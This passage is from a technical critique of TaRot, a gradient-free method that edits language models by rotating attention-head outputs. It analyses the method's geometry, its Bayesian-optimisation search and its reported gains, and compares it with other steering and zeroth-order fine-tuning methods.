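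Singh and colleagues write that rotation edits behaviour without destroying the superposed associations. This is true in the sense that a rotation preserves the length of every head output and the angle between any two of them. In the table, the two outputs are perpendicular before and after the rotation. Turning every pair back by the same angle recovers the originals, which is impossible after deleting a direction. But the later layers and the unembedding are unchanged and still respond to the old directions, so an association rotated to a new direction loses its old effect even though the vector still contains it.

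How much of a head's behaviour changes depends on the size of the angles. If $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th pair of numbers in a head's output $h$, the dot product of the old and new outputs is

$$h\cdot R_\Theta h=\sum_k \cos\theta_k\,\lVert h_{(k)}\rVert^2 .$$

If no angle exceeds 10 degrees, the old and new outputs have a cosine of at least 0.98. But Singh and colleagues allow any angle in the full circle. When the angles are drawn at random from that range, their contributions to the cosine mostly cancel, so the new output is almost perpendicular to the old one. Most permitted settings therefore replace a head's output with a largely unrelated one.

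### Fixed planes

Every rotation turns vectors within one or more planes, and TaRot can choose the angles but not the planes. To justify this form, Singh and colleagues cite the theorem that any orthonormal matrix is "similar" to a block-diagonal one. In this context "similar" means equal after a change of coordinates. For a rotation $Q$ in an even number of dimensions, the theorem gives

$$Q=P\,R_\Theta\,P^\top,$$

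where $P$ sets the planes and $R_\Theta$ the angles. TaRot searches for the angles and never learns $P$, which amounts to setting $P$ to the identity matrix. The theorem therefore doesn't show that TaRot can produce every rotation.

Rotations in $d$ dimensions have $d(d-1)/2$ degrees of freedom, as Bunin, Bylinkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering*. At $d=4096$ that is about 8.4 million, compared with TaRot's 2,048 angles per layer. A fairer comparison counts only rotations that keep the 32 heads separate, which have about 260,000 degrees of freedom, 127 times as many as TaRot uses.

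When a head's output has four numbers, TaRot can rotate the first and second together and the third and fourth together. If that output lies along the first axis and the wanted token lies along the third, no choice of angles turns the output towards the token. TaRot can turn the output away from an unwanted token on the first axis, but only towards the second axis. A general rotation could turn it from the first axis to the third.

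The pairing has no special meaning either. Multiplying $W_V$ by an invertible matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse changes the coordinates inside a head without changing the model's outputs, yet TaRot would rotate different planes in the two versions of the model. Nothing in the method aligns these planes with the associations it is supposed to separate.

Even so, the restriction does little harm when only one context needs correcting. Real vectors usually have some length in every pair of coordinates, and TaRot can rotate each pair separately. For two random directions, the best choice of angles raises their expected cosine from about zero to about 0.79. Correcting many contexts is harder because each may need a different angle for the same pair, and TaRot applies the same angle to all of them.

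Bunin and colleagues learn the planes as well. Their operator rotates vectors only within a subspace of $n$ dimensions and leaves everything outside it unchanged:

$$I+B\,(Q-I)\,B^\top .$$

The $n$ columns of $B$ define the subspace, and $Q$ is a rotation inside it. Specifying even one plane this way takes 8,192 numbers at $d=4096$, four times as many as TaRot uses for a whole layer. Bunin and colleagues find $B$ and $Q$ by gradient descent on a training loss, so the method is a form of training, although the model's weights stay fixed. TaRot's fixed planes leave fewer numbers to search over, which matters more when there are no gradients to guide the search.

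### Storing the rotation in the weights

To merge the rotation into the weights, an engineer replaces $W_O$ in each edited layer with a matrix of the same size:

$$W_O'=W_O\,R_\Theta .$$

Anyone who knows the angles can reverse the change. Since $R_\Theta R_\Theta^\top$ is the identity, multiplying $W_O'$ by $R_\Theta^\top$ recovers the original weights, apart from rounding errors.

TaRot isn't necessarily gentler than rescaling, because it can change the size of a head's contribution without having a parameter for doing so. The rotation preserves the length of the head's output, but the model then applies $W_O$, which stretches some directions more than others. Suppose $W_O$ doubles the first number and halves the second. The unrotated output $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,0)$, with a length of 2. The 53-degree rotation gives $(0.6,0.8)$, which becomes $(1.2,0.4)$, with a length of about 1.26, more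 than a third shorter.

### Planes chosen from data

Later methods choose the plane of rotation from examples. In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) looked for a plane linked to whether a model refuses a request. They ran 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the internal vectors at two points in every layer. At each point they subtracted the average vector for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The difference most similar to all the others became the first axis of the plane. The second was the direction along which the differences varied most, found by principal component analysis. This procedure requires many more examples than TaRot uses, but it computes the plane with simple statistics and needs no search.

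When Vu and Nguyen rotated in a random plane instead, refusal hardly changed in five of the six models. TaRot's arbitrary planes could still have an effect, because TaRot rotates in 2,048 planes at once, which together cover the whole space. But the result suggests that any single angle will rarely affect a particular behaviour much. TaRot would then have to combine many angles to change a behaviour substantially, and each of them also disturbs whatever else lies in its plane.

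The two methods use angles differently as well. TaRot turns every vector by the same amount, whereas Angular Steering turns every vector to the same target angle $\theta$. If $h_P$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the plane, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the perpendicular axes, the new vector is

$$h'=h-h_P+\lVert h_P\rVert\,(\cos\theta\,b_1+\sin\theta\,b_2).$$

With a target of 53 degrees, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would both become $(0.6,0.8)$, losing the difference between them. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) criticises the method for this. It reports that one fixed angle works for a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal, but brought an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

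Vu and Nguyen also built an adaptive version, which rotates a vector only if it has a positive component along the first axis. If the unwanted direction in the earlier example were that axis, $(1,0)$ would rotate and $(0,1)$ would stay unchanged. The second context would then keep its correct answer, which TaRot can't ensure. But like GSS, the adaptive version can't be merged into the weights.

The condition mattered most in small models. Without it, two models with 3 billion parameters often produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, and sometimes refused English prompts in Chinese or other languages. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent. Vu and Nguyen suspect that more unrelated features share the same plane in smaller models. Even with the condition, Qwen2.5-3B scored worse on general benchmarks at target angles between 160 and 280 degrees.

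In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) returned to rotating every vector by the same amount, but only in layers where the averages for harmful and harmless prompts had opposite signs along the first axis. With each method set to the angle that was most effective against refusal, the non-adaptive form of Angular Steering reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from 88 per cent to zero, while Selective Steering left it at 88 per cent.

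| Method | Planes | What happens to the angle | Same matrix for every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaRot | 2,048 per layer, fixed in advance | Changes by a set amount | Yes |
| Angular Steering | One, from averages | Moves to a target | No |
| Adaptive Angular Steering | One, from averages | Moves to a target if the condition holds | No |
| Selective Steering | One, in selected layers | Changes by a set amount | Yes |

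Angular Steering preserves length for any vector and target, because it replaces the part of the vector in the plane with another of equal length and leaves the rest alone. For example, with a target of zero degrees it turns $(3,4,12)$, where only the first two components lie in the plane, into $(5,0,12)$, and both have a length of 13. Dang and Ngo blame the collapse on a failure to preserve length, but their proof wrongly infers that the length must change from the fact that a target of zero degrees can change the vector.

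Selective Steering's advantage must therefore have another source. Dang and Ngo report that performance dropped sharply when they removed either the choice of layers or their form of rotation. The drop from removing the choice of layers fits their account of why some layers are unsuitable. The drop from removing their form of rotation probably occurs because sending all vectors to the same angle erases distinctions between inputs, whereas turning them all by the same amount does not.

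### Whether length matters

Vu and Nguyen base their case for preserving length on the normalisation step in current models. Before each attention and MLP layer, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 divide the residual vector by the root mean square of its entries. This makes vectors that differ only in length identical, so a layer responds only to the direction of its input.

This reasoning doesn't extend to a single attention output, because the model adds that output to the residual stream before the next normalisation. If the stream is $(3,0)$ and the attention output is $(0,4)$, the sum points 53 degrees away from the first axis. Halving the output reduces the angle to 34 degrees. The length of an attention output therefore affects the direction of the sum, and TaRot changes this length indirectly through $W_O$.

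Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the roles of direction and length separately in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from a model's internal vectors. Classifiers given vectors scaled to equal length did almost as well as those given the original vectors, while classifiers given only the lengths did little better than chance, so the information about these concepts is in the direction.

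Keeping the length fixed could nevertheless make the text less fluent. At one layer, three quarters of the way through each model, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every vector until it had a set cosine with the concept's direction. At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated vectors 20 per cent longer than the originals reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered task varied by no more than about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

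Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly steered vector of fixed length has too little room for other information. At a cosine of 0.7, the part unrelated to the concept has only about 71 per cent of the vector's length. But lengthening the vector enlarges both parts equally, and the next layer's normalisation cancels the change. Lengthening does change the vector's size relative to everything that later layers add to it, and this more likely explains the improvement in fluency.

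Two other comparisons in the study also suggest that preserving length is not the main cause of stability. When Aparin and Gaintseva added a fixed steering vector, restoring the original length afterwards hardly changed the results. They also compared two methods that both preserved length, and one produced much higher perplexity than the other at strong settings. How far each token's vector turned seemed to matter more than its length.

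These experiments concern broad concepts and whole residual vectors, so their figures don't apply directly to memorised associations or to TaRot. But they make it unlikely that preserving length alone would protect a model from damage. In TaRot, the length of the final attention output is a by-product of the angles, and it affects the search only through the task score.

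## Choosing the rotation without gradients

TaRot uses Bayesian optimisation to choose its angles, which number 32,768 for Llama-3-8B. This method suits problems in which each trial takes a lot of computation, but it is normally used with far fewer settings, so the main question is whether it still works with this many.

### The search and its objective

The search repeats five steps:

1. Rotate the attention outputs by a proposed set of angles.
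2. Run the rotated model on the 6 to 20 labelled examples.
3. Turn the results into a single score.
4. Fit a statistical model, called the surrogate, to all the angles and scores so far.
5. Use the surrogate to propose the next set of angles.

Singh and colleagues run 150 iterations for each task. On classification tasks, the score is the summed probability of the correct labels. If $T_j$ is the text of example $j$ and $y_j$ its label, the search looks for

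$$\max_{\Theta}\sum_j p(y_j\mid T_j,\Theta).$$

This sum is the number of examples the model would get right on average if it drew its answers according to their probabilities. Ordinary training adds up the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives more weight to hard examples. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the logarithm but only 0.009 to TaRot's score. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 0.4 to the logarithm and 0.2 to TaRot's score. TaRot therefore gains most from examples on which the model is undecided.

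Singh and colleagues put a random number of solved examples, from 0 to 6, before the question to stop the angles from fitting only one style of prompt. If that number changes between trials, the same angles can receive different scores, so the surrogate has to allow for this noise.

Free text has no single correct label, so for generation tasks the rotated model writes a full response and a separate reward model scores it. In the 2024 paper, Singh and colleagues write that they minimise the total score, but the equation that follows maximises it. The 2025 version omits the equation and keeps "minimize", although it describes the score as a measure of how desirable a response is. The right direction depends on the reward model, since a high score means a positive film review on one task and toxic text on the other. The reported scores moved in the right direction on both tasks, so the mistake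 is probably in the description rather than the code.

### Gaussian processes and expected improvement

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which predicts a score for any set of angles and attaches an uncertainty to it. It relies on a kernel $k(\theta,\theta')$, a function that specifies how closely the scores of two settings should be related. Let $s$ be the column of scores so far, shifted to average zero, and $K$ the matrix of kernel values between the settings already tried. Let $k_*$ be the column of kernel values between a new setting and each of those, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise. The predicted mean and variance are

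$$\mu(\theta)=k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}s,\qquad v(\theta)=k(\theta,\theta)-k_*^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}k_* .$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of earlier scores, and the uncertainty shrinks close to settings already tried.

The search next tries the setting with the greatest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which its score would beat the best so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score is 14 out of 20. One candidate has a predicted score of 13.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has 13.0 with a standard deviation of 1. Both predictions are one standard deviation below the best, but the expected improvement is about 0.008 for the first and 0.083 for the second. The search would try the second because it has a realistic chance of a large gain. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of expected improvement. The logarithm has its maximum at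 the same setting but is easier to maximise, because expected improvement is almost exactly zero over most of the space.

### Why many angles are a problem

The standard Matérn kernel depends only on the distance between two settings, and random settings become almost equally far apart as the number of angles grows. With two angles drawn at random from the full circle, the distance between settings typically varies by nearly half of its average, compared with about 0.3 per cent for 32,768 angles. The surrogate then can't use distance to identify which earlier trials are relevant to a new one.

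Singh and colleagues replace the Matérn kernel with that of an infinitely wide neural network. The network takes the angles as input and outputs a score, and its weights are drawn at random. The kernel is the covariance between its outputs for two settings of the angles, taken over all draws of the weights. At infinite width this covariance has an exact formula, so the kernel can be computed without training a network. The network has 12 hidden layers, so the calculation repeats the same step 12 times. The result depends on the lengths of the two vectors of angles and the cosine between them, so two pairs of settings can be equally far apart and still have different kernel values. Singh and colleagues consider this an advantage because rotations may have different effects in different parts of the space.

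But cosines also become nearly uniform in many dimensions. The cosine between two random settings of 32,768 angles between 0 and $2\pi$ is almost always within 0.01 of 0.75, so the new kernel also treats random settings as about equally related. It can distinguish settings close to an earlier trial, which would make the search mostly local around its best results. Neither kernel treats 0 and $2\pi$ as the same rotation unless the angles are first converted to sines and cosines, which Singh and colleagues don't mention doing.

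The number of trials is an even tighter limit. If the score were a linear function of the angles, 150 trials could determine its slope in at most 149 of 32,768 directions. Singh and colleagues point out that TaRot has far fewer angles than the model has weights, but the number of trials is a more relevant comparison, and TaRot has over 200 angles per trial.

The search could still succeed if the score depended mainly on a few combinations of angles. There is some evidence that language models can be adapted by adjusting only a few values. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that reached 91 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by training just 13 parameters of a Qwen2.5 model. Singh and colleagues did not test whether TaRot's score depends mainly on a few combinations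 of its angles.

### Results with more layers

Their closest test is an ablation on Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers and 2,560 angles per layer. They rotated the first 6, 12 and 24 layers, and then either 32 (according to the table of results without solved examples) or 36 (according to the text). In Navigate, the model must judge whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point, and in Winowhy, whether an explanation of what a pronoun refers to is correct. The table gives F1 scores.

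| Rotated layers | Angles | Navigate, no solved examples | Winowhy, no solved examples | Navigate, with solved examples | Winowhy, with solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.424 | 0.723 | 0.527 | 0.691 |
| First 6 | 15,360 | 0.450 | 0.723 | 0.549 | 0.733 |
| First 12 | 30,720 | 0.432 | 0.715 | 0.556 | 0.730 |
| First 24 | 61,440 | 0.480 | 0.732 | 0.605 | 0.759 |
| First 32 or 36 | 81,920 or 92,160 | 0.439 | 0.712 | 0.601 | 0.735 |

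Singh and colleagues attribute the drop in the last row to the larger number of angles, which makes it harder for the search to converge. This is plausible, because setting the extra angles to zero would reproduce any solution for 24 layers, so the best achievable score on the labelled examples can't fall as layers are added. A worse result must come from a poorer search, from angles that fit the few examples too closely, or from chance.

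The other rows fit the explanation less well. Going from 12 to 24 layers doubled the number of angles, yet all four scores rose. With solved examples, going from 24 to 36 layers barely changed the result on Navigate. Singh and colleagues give one score per setting and don't report the spread across repeated searches, so some of these differences may be noise. Rotating six later layers instead of the first six would help separate the effects of location and number of angles.

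### What a random search would show

Singh and colleagues do not compare TaRot with random search, which would draw 150 sets of angles at random, keep the one that scores best on the same examples, and test it on new ones. If random search matched TaRot, the surrogate would be adding nothing, and the gains would come from picking the best of many trials. Random angles from the full circle would disrupt most of the rotated heads, so a fair comparison should also include draws from a narrow range around zero.

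The best of many trials can look impressive by chance. Suppose 150 settings all have a true accuracy of 70 per cent and make independent errors on 20 examples. The luckiest will typically get 18 or 19 right. The effect should be smaller in TaRot, because real settings share many errors and summed probabilities are less noisy than counts of correct answers. But TaRot uses many trials and few examples, and both make the effect larger.

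Cendra and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with random search for a different kind of edit. They changed the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters along 64 random directions and also searched over the size of the change. Each method had 200 trials, all scored on a selection set, which for GSM8K contained 200 problems. Bayesian optimisation found a higher selection score in all seven combinations of task and model, by 1.6 to 10 percentage points. On new problems it was ahead in five of the seven, though in one of these by only a quarter of a point.

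The two exceptions were on MATH500, a harder set of mathematics problems. Bayesian optimisation had the highest selection scores there but scored lower than both random search and the unedited model on new problems. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, its selection score rose from 37.0 to 44.6 per cent while its test accuracy fell from 30.7 to 28.6 per cent. In a GSM8K run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, selection scores among the best candidates rose from 80 to 88 per cent, but test accuracy stayed at about 68 per cent.

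These results show that a surrogate can beat random search when there are 65 settings to tune. They offer less support for TaRot, which has about 500 times as many settings on Llama-3-8B and at most a tenth as many examples. The overfitting on MATH500 suggests that TaRot may also overfit, because a better search can fit a small set of examples more closely without improving the model.

Random search can also work well. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all of a model's weights, kept the 50 best of up to 5,000 noisy versions and combined their answers by voting. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The share of random changes that improved performance on a task grew with model size, so the random-search control matters most for larger models.

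Gan and Isola also found that changes which helped one task often hurt others, and that part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. Both findings are relevant to TaRot. The F1 score might rise after rotation because the model is more likely to reply with just the label, not because the rotation removed a spurious link between tokens.

### Searching fewer settings

Some methods reduce the number of settings to search. Rank-1 steering adds a single vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model runs, so only the layer and the strength have to be chosen. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, built a vector for each of 20 traits, such as humour or sycophancy, by averaging the differences between 500 pairs of responses, one with the trait and one without. In each trial, the steered model answered 100 questions, and another model rated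 the answers for the trait and for coherence.

Robertson and colleagues searched with a tree-structured Parzen estimator. Like a Gaussian process, it learns from earlier trials, but it models where good and bad settings occur and proposes settings more typical of the good ones. Llama 3.3 70B has 720 combinations of nine strengths and 80 layers, and each search had 50 trials. Across three models, the search took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95 per cent of the best result found in the same run.

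Restricting the search to the 15 layers where the difference vectors, measured just before the response began, agreed most in direction reduced the average to 8.2 trials and hardly changed the best result. However, it noticeably worsened steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and trait, by up to 10.8 points out of 100. The trial count can also mislead, because a run that never finds a good setting can still quickly reach 95 per cent of its own poor best result. A trial took about four or five minutes, so even with just two settings to search, 50 trials would take roughly four hours.

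In *BOReFT*, Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026) use gradient training to create a small space for Bayesian optimisation to search. They first train 64 numbers that modify one internal vector of a frozen language model, so that different values make it produce different words or molecules. Bayesian optimisation then searches over these values with no further training. In one test, the task was to find a hidden word using only a score for how close each guess was in meaning. With 500 guesses, the method found words outside its training set in 8 of 15 runs, compared with 3 for the best competing method.

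Success depended heavily on the size of the search space. When Agarwal and colleagues widened the range of each of the 64 numbers by about 23 per cent on average, the volume grew 471,000-fold and successes fell from 8 to 4. A larger expansion reduced them to zero. They used a Matérn kernel with a small learned transformation of those numbers, so a distance-based kernel can work well once training has produced a compact space. TaRot allows the full circle for every angle, without first narrowing the range.

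| Search | Settings | Trials | Gradient training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues | 2 | 50 | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 64 | 500 | Yes |
| Cendra and colleagues | 65 | 200 | No |
| TaRot on Llama-3-8B | 32,768 | 150 | No |

The three smaller searches suggest ways to make TaRot easier to search, although none of them targeted memorised associations. For example, using one angle per head would reduce Llama-3-8B's 32,768 angles to 512, but would give less control within each head.

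### Training all the weights without backpropagation

Avoiding backpropagation does not limit a method to small edits. Evolution strategies can change every weight in a model using only forward passes, the ordinary calculations by which it produces output. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) create 30 versions of a model in each round by adding different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all the weights. They score each version, convert the scores to standard deviations above or below the average, $Z_n$, and update the weights:

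$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30}Z_n\,\varepsilon_n .$$

The update moves the weights towards noise that scored well and away from noise that scored badly, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Unlike random search, which keeps only the best-scoring version, this method combines information from all 30 versions and repeats the process from the new weights.

Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 10.0 to 60.5 per cent, while the best of three reinforcement-learning runs with backpropagation reached 32.5 per cent. Evolution strategies also outperformed reinforcement learning on the other six models they tested. Cendra and colleagues' single-step search reached only about 20 per cent on the same task and model, though with a different budget and set-up.

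Zeroth-order fine-tuning is closely related. *GRZO* (2026) describes its best-known form, MeZO, which picks a random direction $\xi$ across all the weights and measures the loss a small distance $\mu$ to either side:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\frac{L(\theta+\mu\xi)-L(\theta-\mu\xi)}{2\mu}\,\xi .$$

If the two losses are 2.01 and 1.99 and $\mu$ is 0.001, the estimated slope is 10, and the weights move opposite to $\xi$. The computer can recreate $\xi$ from a random seed instead of storing it, so training takes little more memory than running the model. Both families work without exact derivatives, but their updates approximate gradient steps, so they are better described as fine-tuning without backpropagation than as gradient-free editing.

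*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that zeroth-order methods and evolution strategies overlap and differ mainly in how researchers use them. Work on zeroth-order methods mostly deals with fixed objectives, while evolution strategies for reasoning score newly generated answers. Evolution strategies can also handle objectives that backpropagation can't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to compare a model's answer to a question with its separate answer to a question about its own knowledge.

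These methods can work with small datasets. *AdaMeZO* (2026) reports tests on RoBERTa-large, a model with about 350 million parameters, using 16 labelled examples per class. MeZO averaged 64.8 per cent over six classification tasks. The paper's new method, which adapts its steps to the shape of the loss, averaged 1.2 percentage points higher.

The main drawback of gradient-free search is that it needs many forward passes. A random direction in a space of billions of weights is almost perpendicular to the best one, so each step makes little progress. *ConMeZO* (Behric, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws directions close to a running average of earlier steps, which made training up to twice as fast. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that similar methods matched ordinary fine-tuning in earlier studies of supervised fine-tuning, but that training a model from scratch requires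 far more noisy versions of it per step.

In principle, either family could suppress a memorised passage by penalising recitation. With an exact-match score, however, all 30 versions in a round might still recite the passage and score the same, so the update would have no direction. Token accuracy or the probability of the passage would give a usable signal much earlier.

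## What the rotation experiments found

Singh and colleagues tested TaRot on six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It raised scores on most tasks. But when the prompts contained no solved examples, half of the total gain came from one True/False task, where TaRot may just have changed which answer the models give more often.

### Classification scores

Two of the four classification tasks were Navigate, the True/False task about lists of movements, and Winowhy, the task about explanations of pronouns. The other two were AG News, in which the model sorts a news article into World, Sports, Business or Science, and Entailed Polarity, in which it answers a yes-or-no question about a one-sentence fact. For example, given "Ed remembered to go", the answer to "Did Ed go?" is yes.

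The table gives F1 averaged over the four tasks. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contained no solved examples, and "few-shot" that it contained six.

| Model | Zero-shot: unedited | Rescaling | TaRot | Few-shot: unedited | Rescaling | TaRot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.563 | 0.547 | 0.705 | 0.537 | 0.579 | 0.659 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.697 | 0.641 | 0.708 | 0.691 | 0.618 | 0.724 |
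| Mistral-7B | 0.543 | 0.642 | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.658 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.591 | 0.496 | 0.721 | 0.693 | 0.480 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.666 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.709 | 0.583 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.803 | 0.728 | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.793 | 0.835 |

Across the 48 combinations of model, task and prompt type, TaRot improved on the unedited model in 41, tied in three and did worse in four. With no solved examples in the prompt, it lowered Qwen2-1.5B's score on Entailed Polarity from 1.000 to 0.980 and Qwen2.5-32B's on Winowhy from 0.788 to 0.767. With solved examples, it lowered Mistral-7B's score by 0.007 on AG News and 0.040 on Navigate. Gains this consistent are unlikely to be noise, although many are small.

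Rescaling beat TaRot in seven of the 48 combinations, but its average was below the unedited model's in ten of the table's twelve comparisons. Singh and colleagues attribute this to superposition, and add that large fluctuations make the search harder. The second reason may matter more. Setting every factor to 1 reproduces the unedited model, so the best available factors can't do worse than that model on the labelled examples. When rescaling cut Llama-3-8B's few-shot average from 0.693 to 0.480, either the search missed good factors or the chosen factors fitted the few examples too closely. The comparison therefore doesn't show that rotation is the better kind of edit.

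The comparison with Eigenpruning is less complete, because the method ran out of memory on the four larger models. Eigenpruning treats a weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each with a strength called a singular value, and removes some of them. It chooses which to remove by attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, so it is not gradient-free. Singh and colleagues add that it requires fine-tuning the model first. Eigenpruning raised Qwen2-1.5B's zero-shot average from 0.563 to 0.586 but cut Phi-3-mini's from 0.697 to 0.472, with Phi-3-mini's Winowhy score falling from 0.588 to 0.099.

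### The size of the gains

Singh and colleagues describe their per-model gains as relative improvements, but the figures are close to absolute differences in F1. The next table compares the reported gains with values recalculated from the zero-shot scores. One point is 0.01 of F1.

| Model | Published "relative" gain | Difference in points | Actual relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 13.7% | 14.2 | 25.2% |
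| Phi-3-mini | 1.1% | 1.1 | 1.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.9% | 8.9 | 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 13.0 | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2% | 3.2 | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.3% | 1.0 | 1.2% |

The mean gain is 6.9 points without solved examples and 5.0 points with them, whereas the headline improvements are 15.6 and 14 per cent. Averaging the relative changes for the 24 combinations of model and task gives 13.8 per cent with solved examples, which rounds to the headline 14. The same calculation gives 25.6 per cent without solved examples, so "15.6" may be a misprint.

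That way of averaging also gives great weight to low starting scores. Llama-3-8B's rise on Navigate from 0.155 to 0.464 counts as a gain of 199 per cent, while its rise on AG News from 0.662 to 0.718 counts as 8 per cent. The 2024 paper's headline zero-shot gain is 23.81 per cent, but its four per-model gains average 17.9 per cent. The average matches the headline only if Phi-3-mini's 2.63 per cent is entered as 26.3.

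### Navigate and answer bias

Navigate accounts for half of the total zero-shot gain and 42 per cent of the few-shot gain. The zero-shot gains of Qwen2-1.5B (0.342) and Llama-3-8B (0.309) on Navigate make up about 40 per cent of the zero-shot gain over all models and tasks. Without Navigate, the mean zero-shot gain falls from 6.9 to 4.6 points.

Several Navigate scores look like those of a model that gives the same answer to every question. Suppose that answer is correct for a share $q$ of the questions. Its precision is $q$ and its recall is 1, while F1 for the other answer is zero. If each answer's F1 counts in proportion to how often that answer is correct, the overall score is

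$$q\cdot\frac{2q}{1+q}=\frac{2q^2}{1+q}.$$

This gives 0.155 for $q=0.32$ and 0.550 for $q=0.68$. The unedited Llama-3-8B scored 0.155, and rescaling brought both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to 0.550. The two values of $q$ add up to 1, as they would if the unedited model always gave one answer and the rescaled models always gave the other. This is an inference, because Singh and colleagues don't say how they averaged F1 and don't publish the individual answers. But it would explain why the two rescaled models have identical scores.

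The few-shot results contain more repeated values. Rescaling scored 0.196 on three models, and TaRot scored the same on Mistral-7B. By the same formula, this score is consistent with always giving one answer that is correct for about 37 per cent of questions. Always giving the opposite answer would score about 0.492. TaRot scored 0.494 on both Qwen2-1.5B and Phi-3-mini, so some of the models it improved may also have been giving the same answer almost every time.

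Without solved examples, TaRot scored below 0.550 on Navigate in five of the six models. If the inference is right, a program that always chose the more common answer would have scored higher than all five. The best results with solved examples need another explanation, because Llama-3-8B rose from 0.645 to 0.727 and Qwen2.5-14B from 0.527 to 0.605, both above what a constant answer should score. Still, a milder preference for one answer could have lowered the unedited models' scores.

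A rotation can change such a preference without improving the model's reasoning. Write a head's output as $h=\bar h+\delta$, where $\bar h$ is the average over all questions in the task and $\delta$ is what differs for this question. TaRot changes the output by

$$(R_\Theta-I)\,h=(R_\Theta-I)\,\bar h+(R_\Theta-I)\,\delta .$$

The first term is the same for every question, so it acts like a fixed vector added to the model and can raise the score of "True" or "False" on all of them. All questions in a task share their instructions and format, so $\bar h$ may be a large part of $h$.

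Answer bias is common, and there is a much simpler way to correct it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, tested 12 open models on questions with two to four possible answers. They measured the average log-probability of each answer on a small calibration set $C$, in which every answer was correct equally often, and subtracted it from the log-probability for each new question:

$$s(y\mid x)=\log p(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\log p(y\mid x').$$

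Suppose a model gives "True" an average log-probability of −0.3 and "False" −1.8. On a new question it gives them −0.6 and −0.9, so it would normally answer "True". Subtracting the averages gives scores of −0.3 and 0.9, so the answer becomes "False", because "False" is much more probable than usual for this model.

The correction raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a set of yes-or-no reading questions from 59.0 to 87.9 per cent. The instruction-tuned version already scored 86.6 per cent and gained only 2.1 points. Across four sets of such questions, that version gained between 0 and 5.8 points. Since TaRot's six models are all instruction-tuned, bias may explain little of the improvement where the unedited model already did well. However, a score of 0.155 on a True/False task suggests an extreme bias.

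Bhatt and Ivanova mostly used 100 calibration questions, but found that larger sets improved accuracy only slightly over sets of 20. For a True/False task, the correction needs two numbers, while TaRot needs thousands of angles. TaRot uses at most 20 labelled examples, so the correction could be tested on the same data. Without that test, one can't tell how much of TaRot's gain requires a change inside the model.

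Reporting accuracy for each answer separately would also help. Reif and Schwartz (2024) examined ten models, including Mistral-7B, on 279 tasks in *Beyond Performance*. They measured bias by dividing the spread in accuracy between answers by overall accuracy, so a model that does equally well on every answer scores zero. A model that always gave the same answer to True/False questions, and was right 68 per cent of the time, would score 0.78. The Llama-2 models averaged 0.6 or more with at most two solved examples, and about 0.4 with eight. The other models showed similar trends. Solved examples therefore reduce the bias, which fits the smaller few-shot gains from TaRot.

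Another test would be to swap the meanings of the labels, telling the model to answer "False" when the movements lead back to the start. If TaRot improved the model's navigation, it should still raise accuracy after the swap, but if it only made one word more likely, it should lower accuracy.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran this kind of test on function vectors, which are averages of attention-head outputs that an experimenter adds to the residual stream. The unedited models followed the new labels, but the vector's effect did not reverse with them and remained partly tied to the original word. Function vectors differ from rotations, so the result doesn't carry over directly to TaRot, but it shows that editing a model's activations can raise a task score partly by favouring a particular label.

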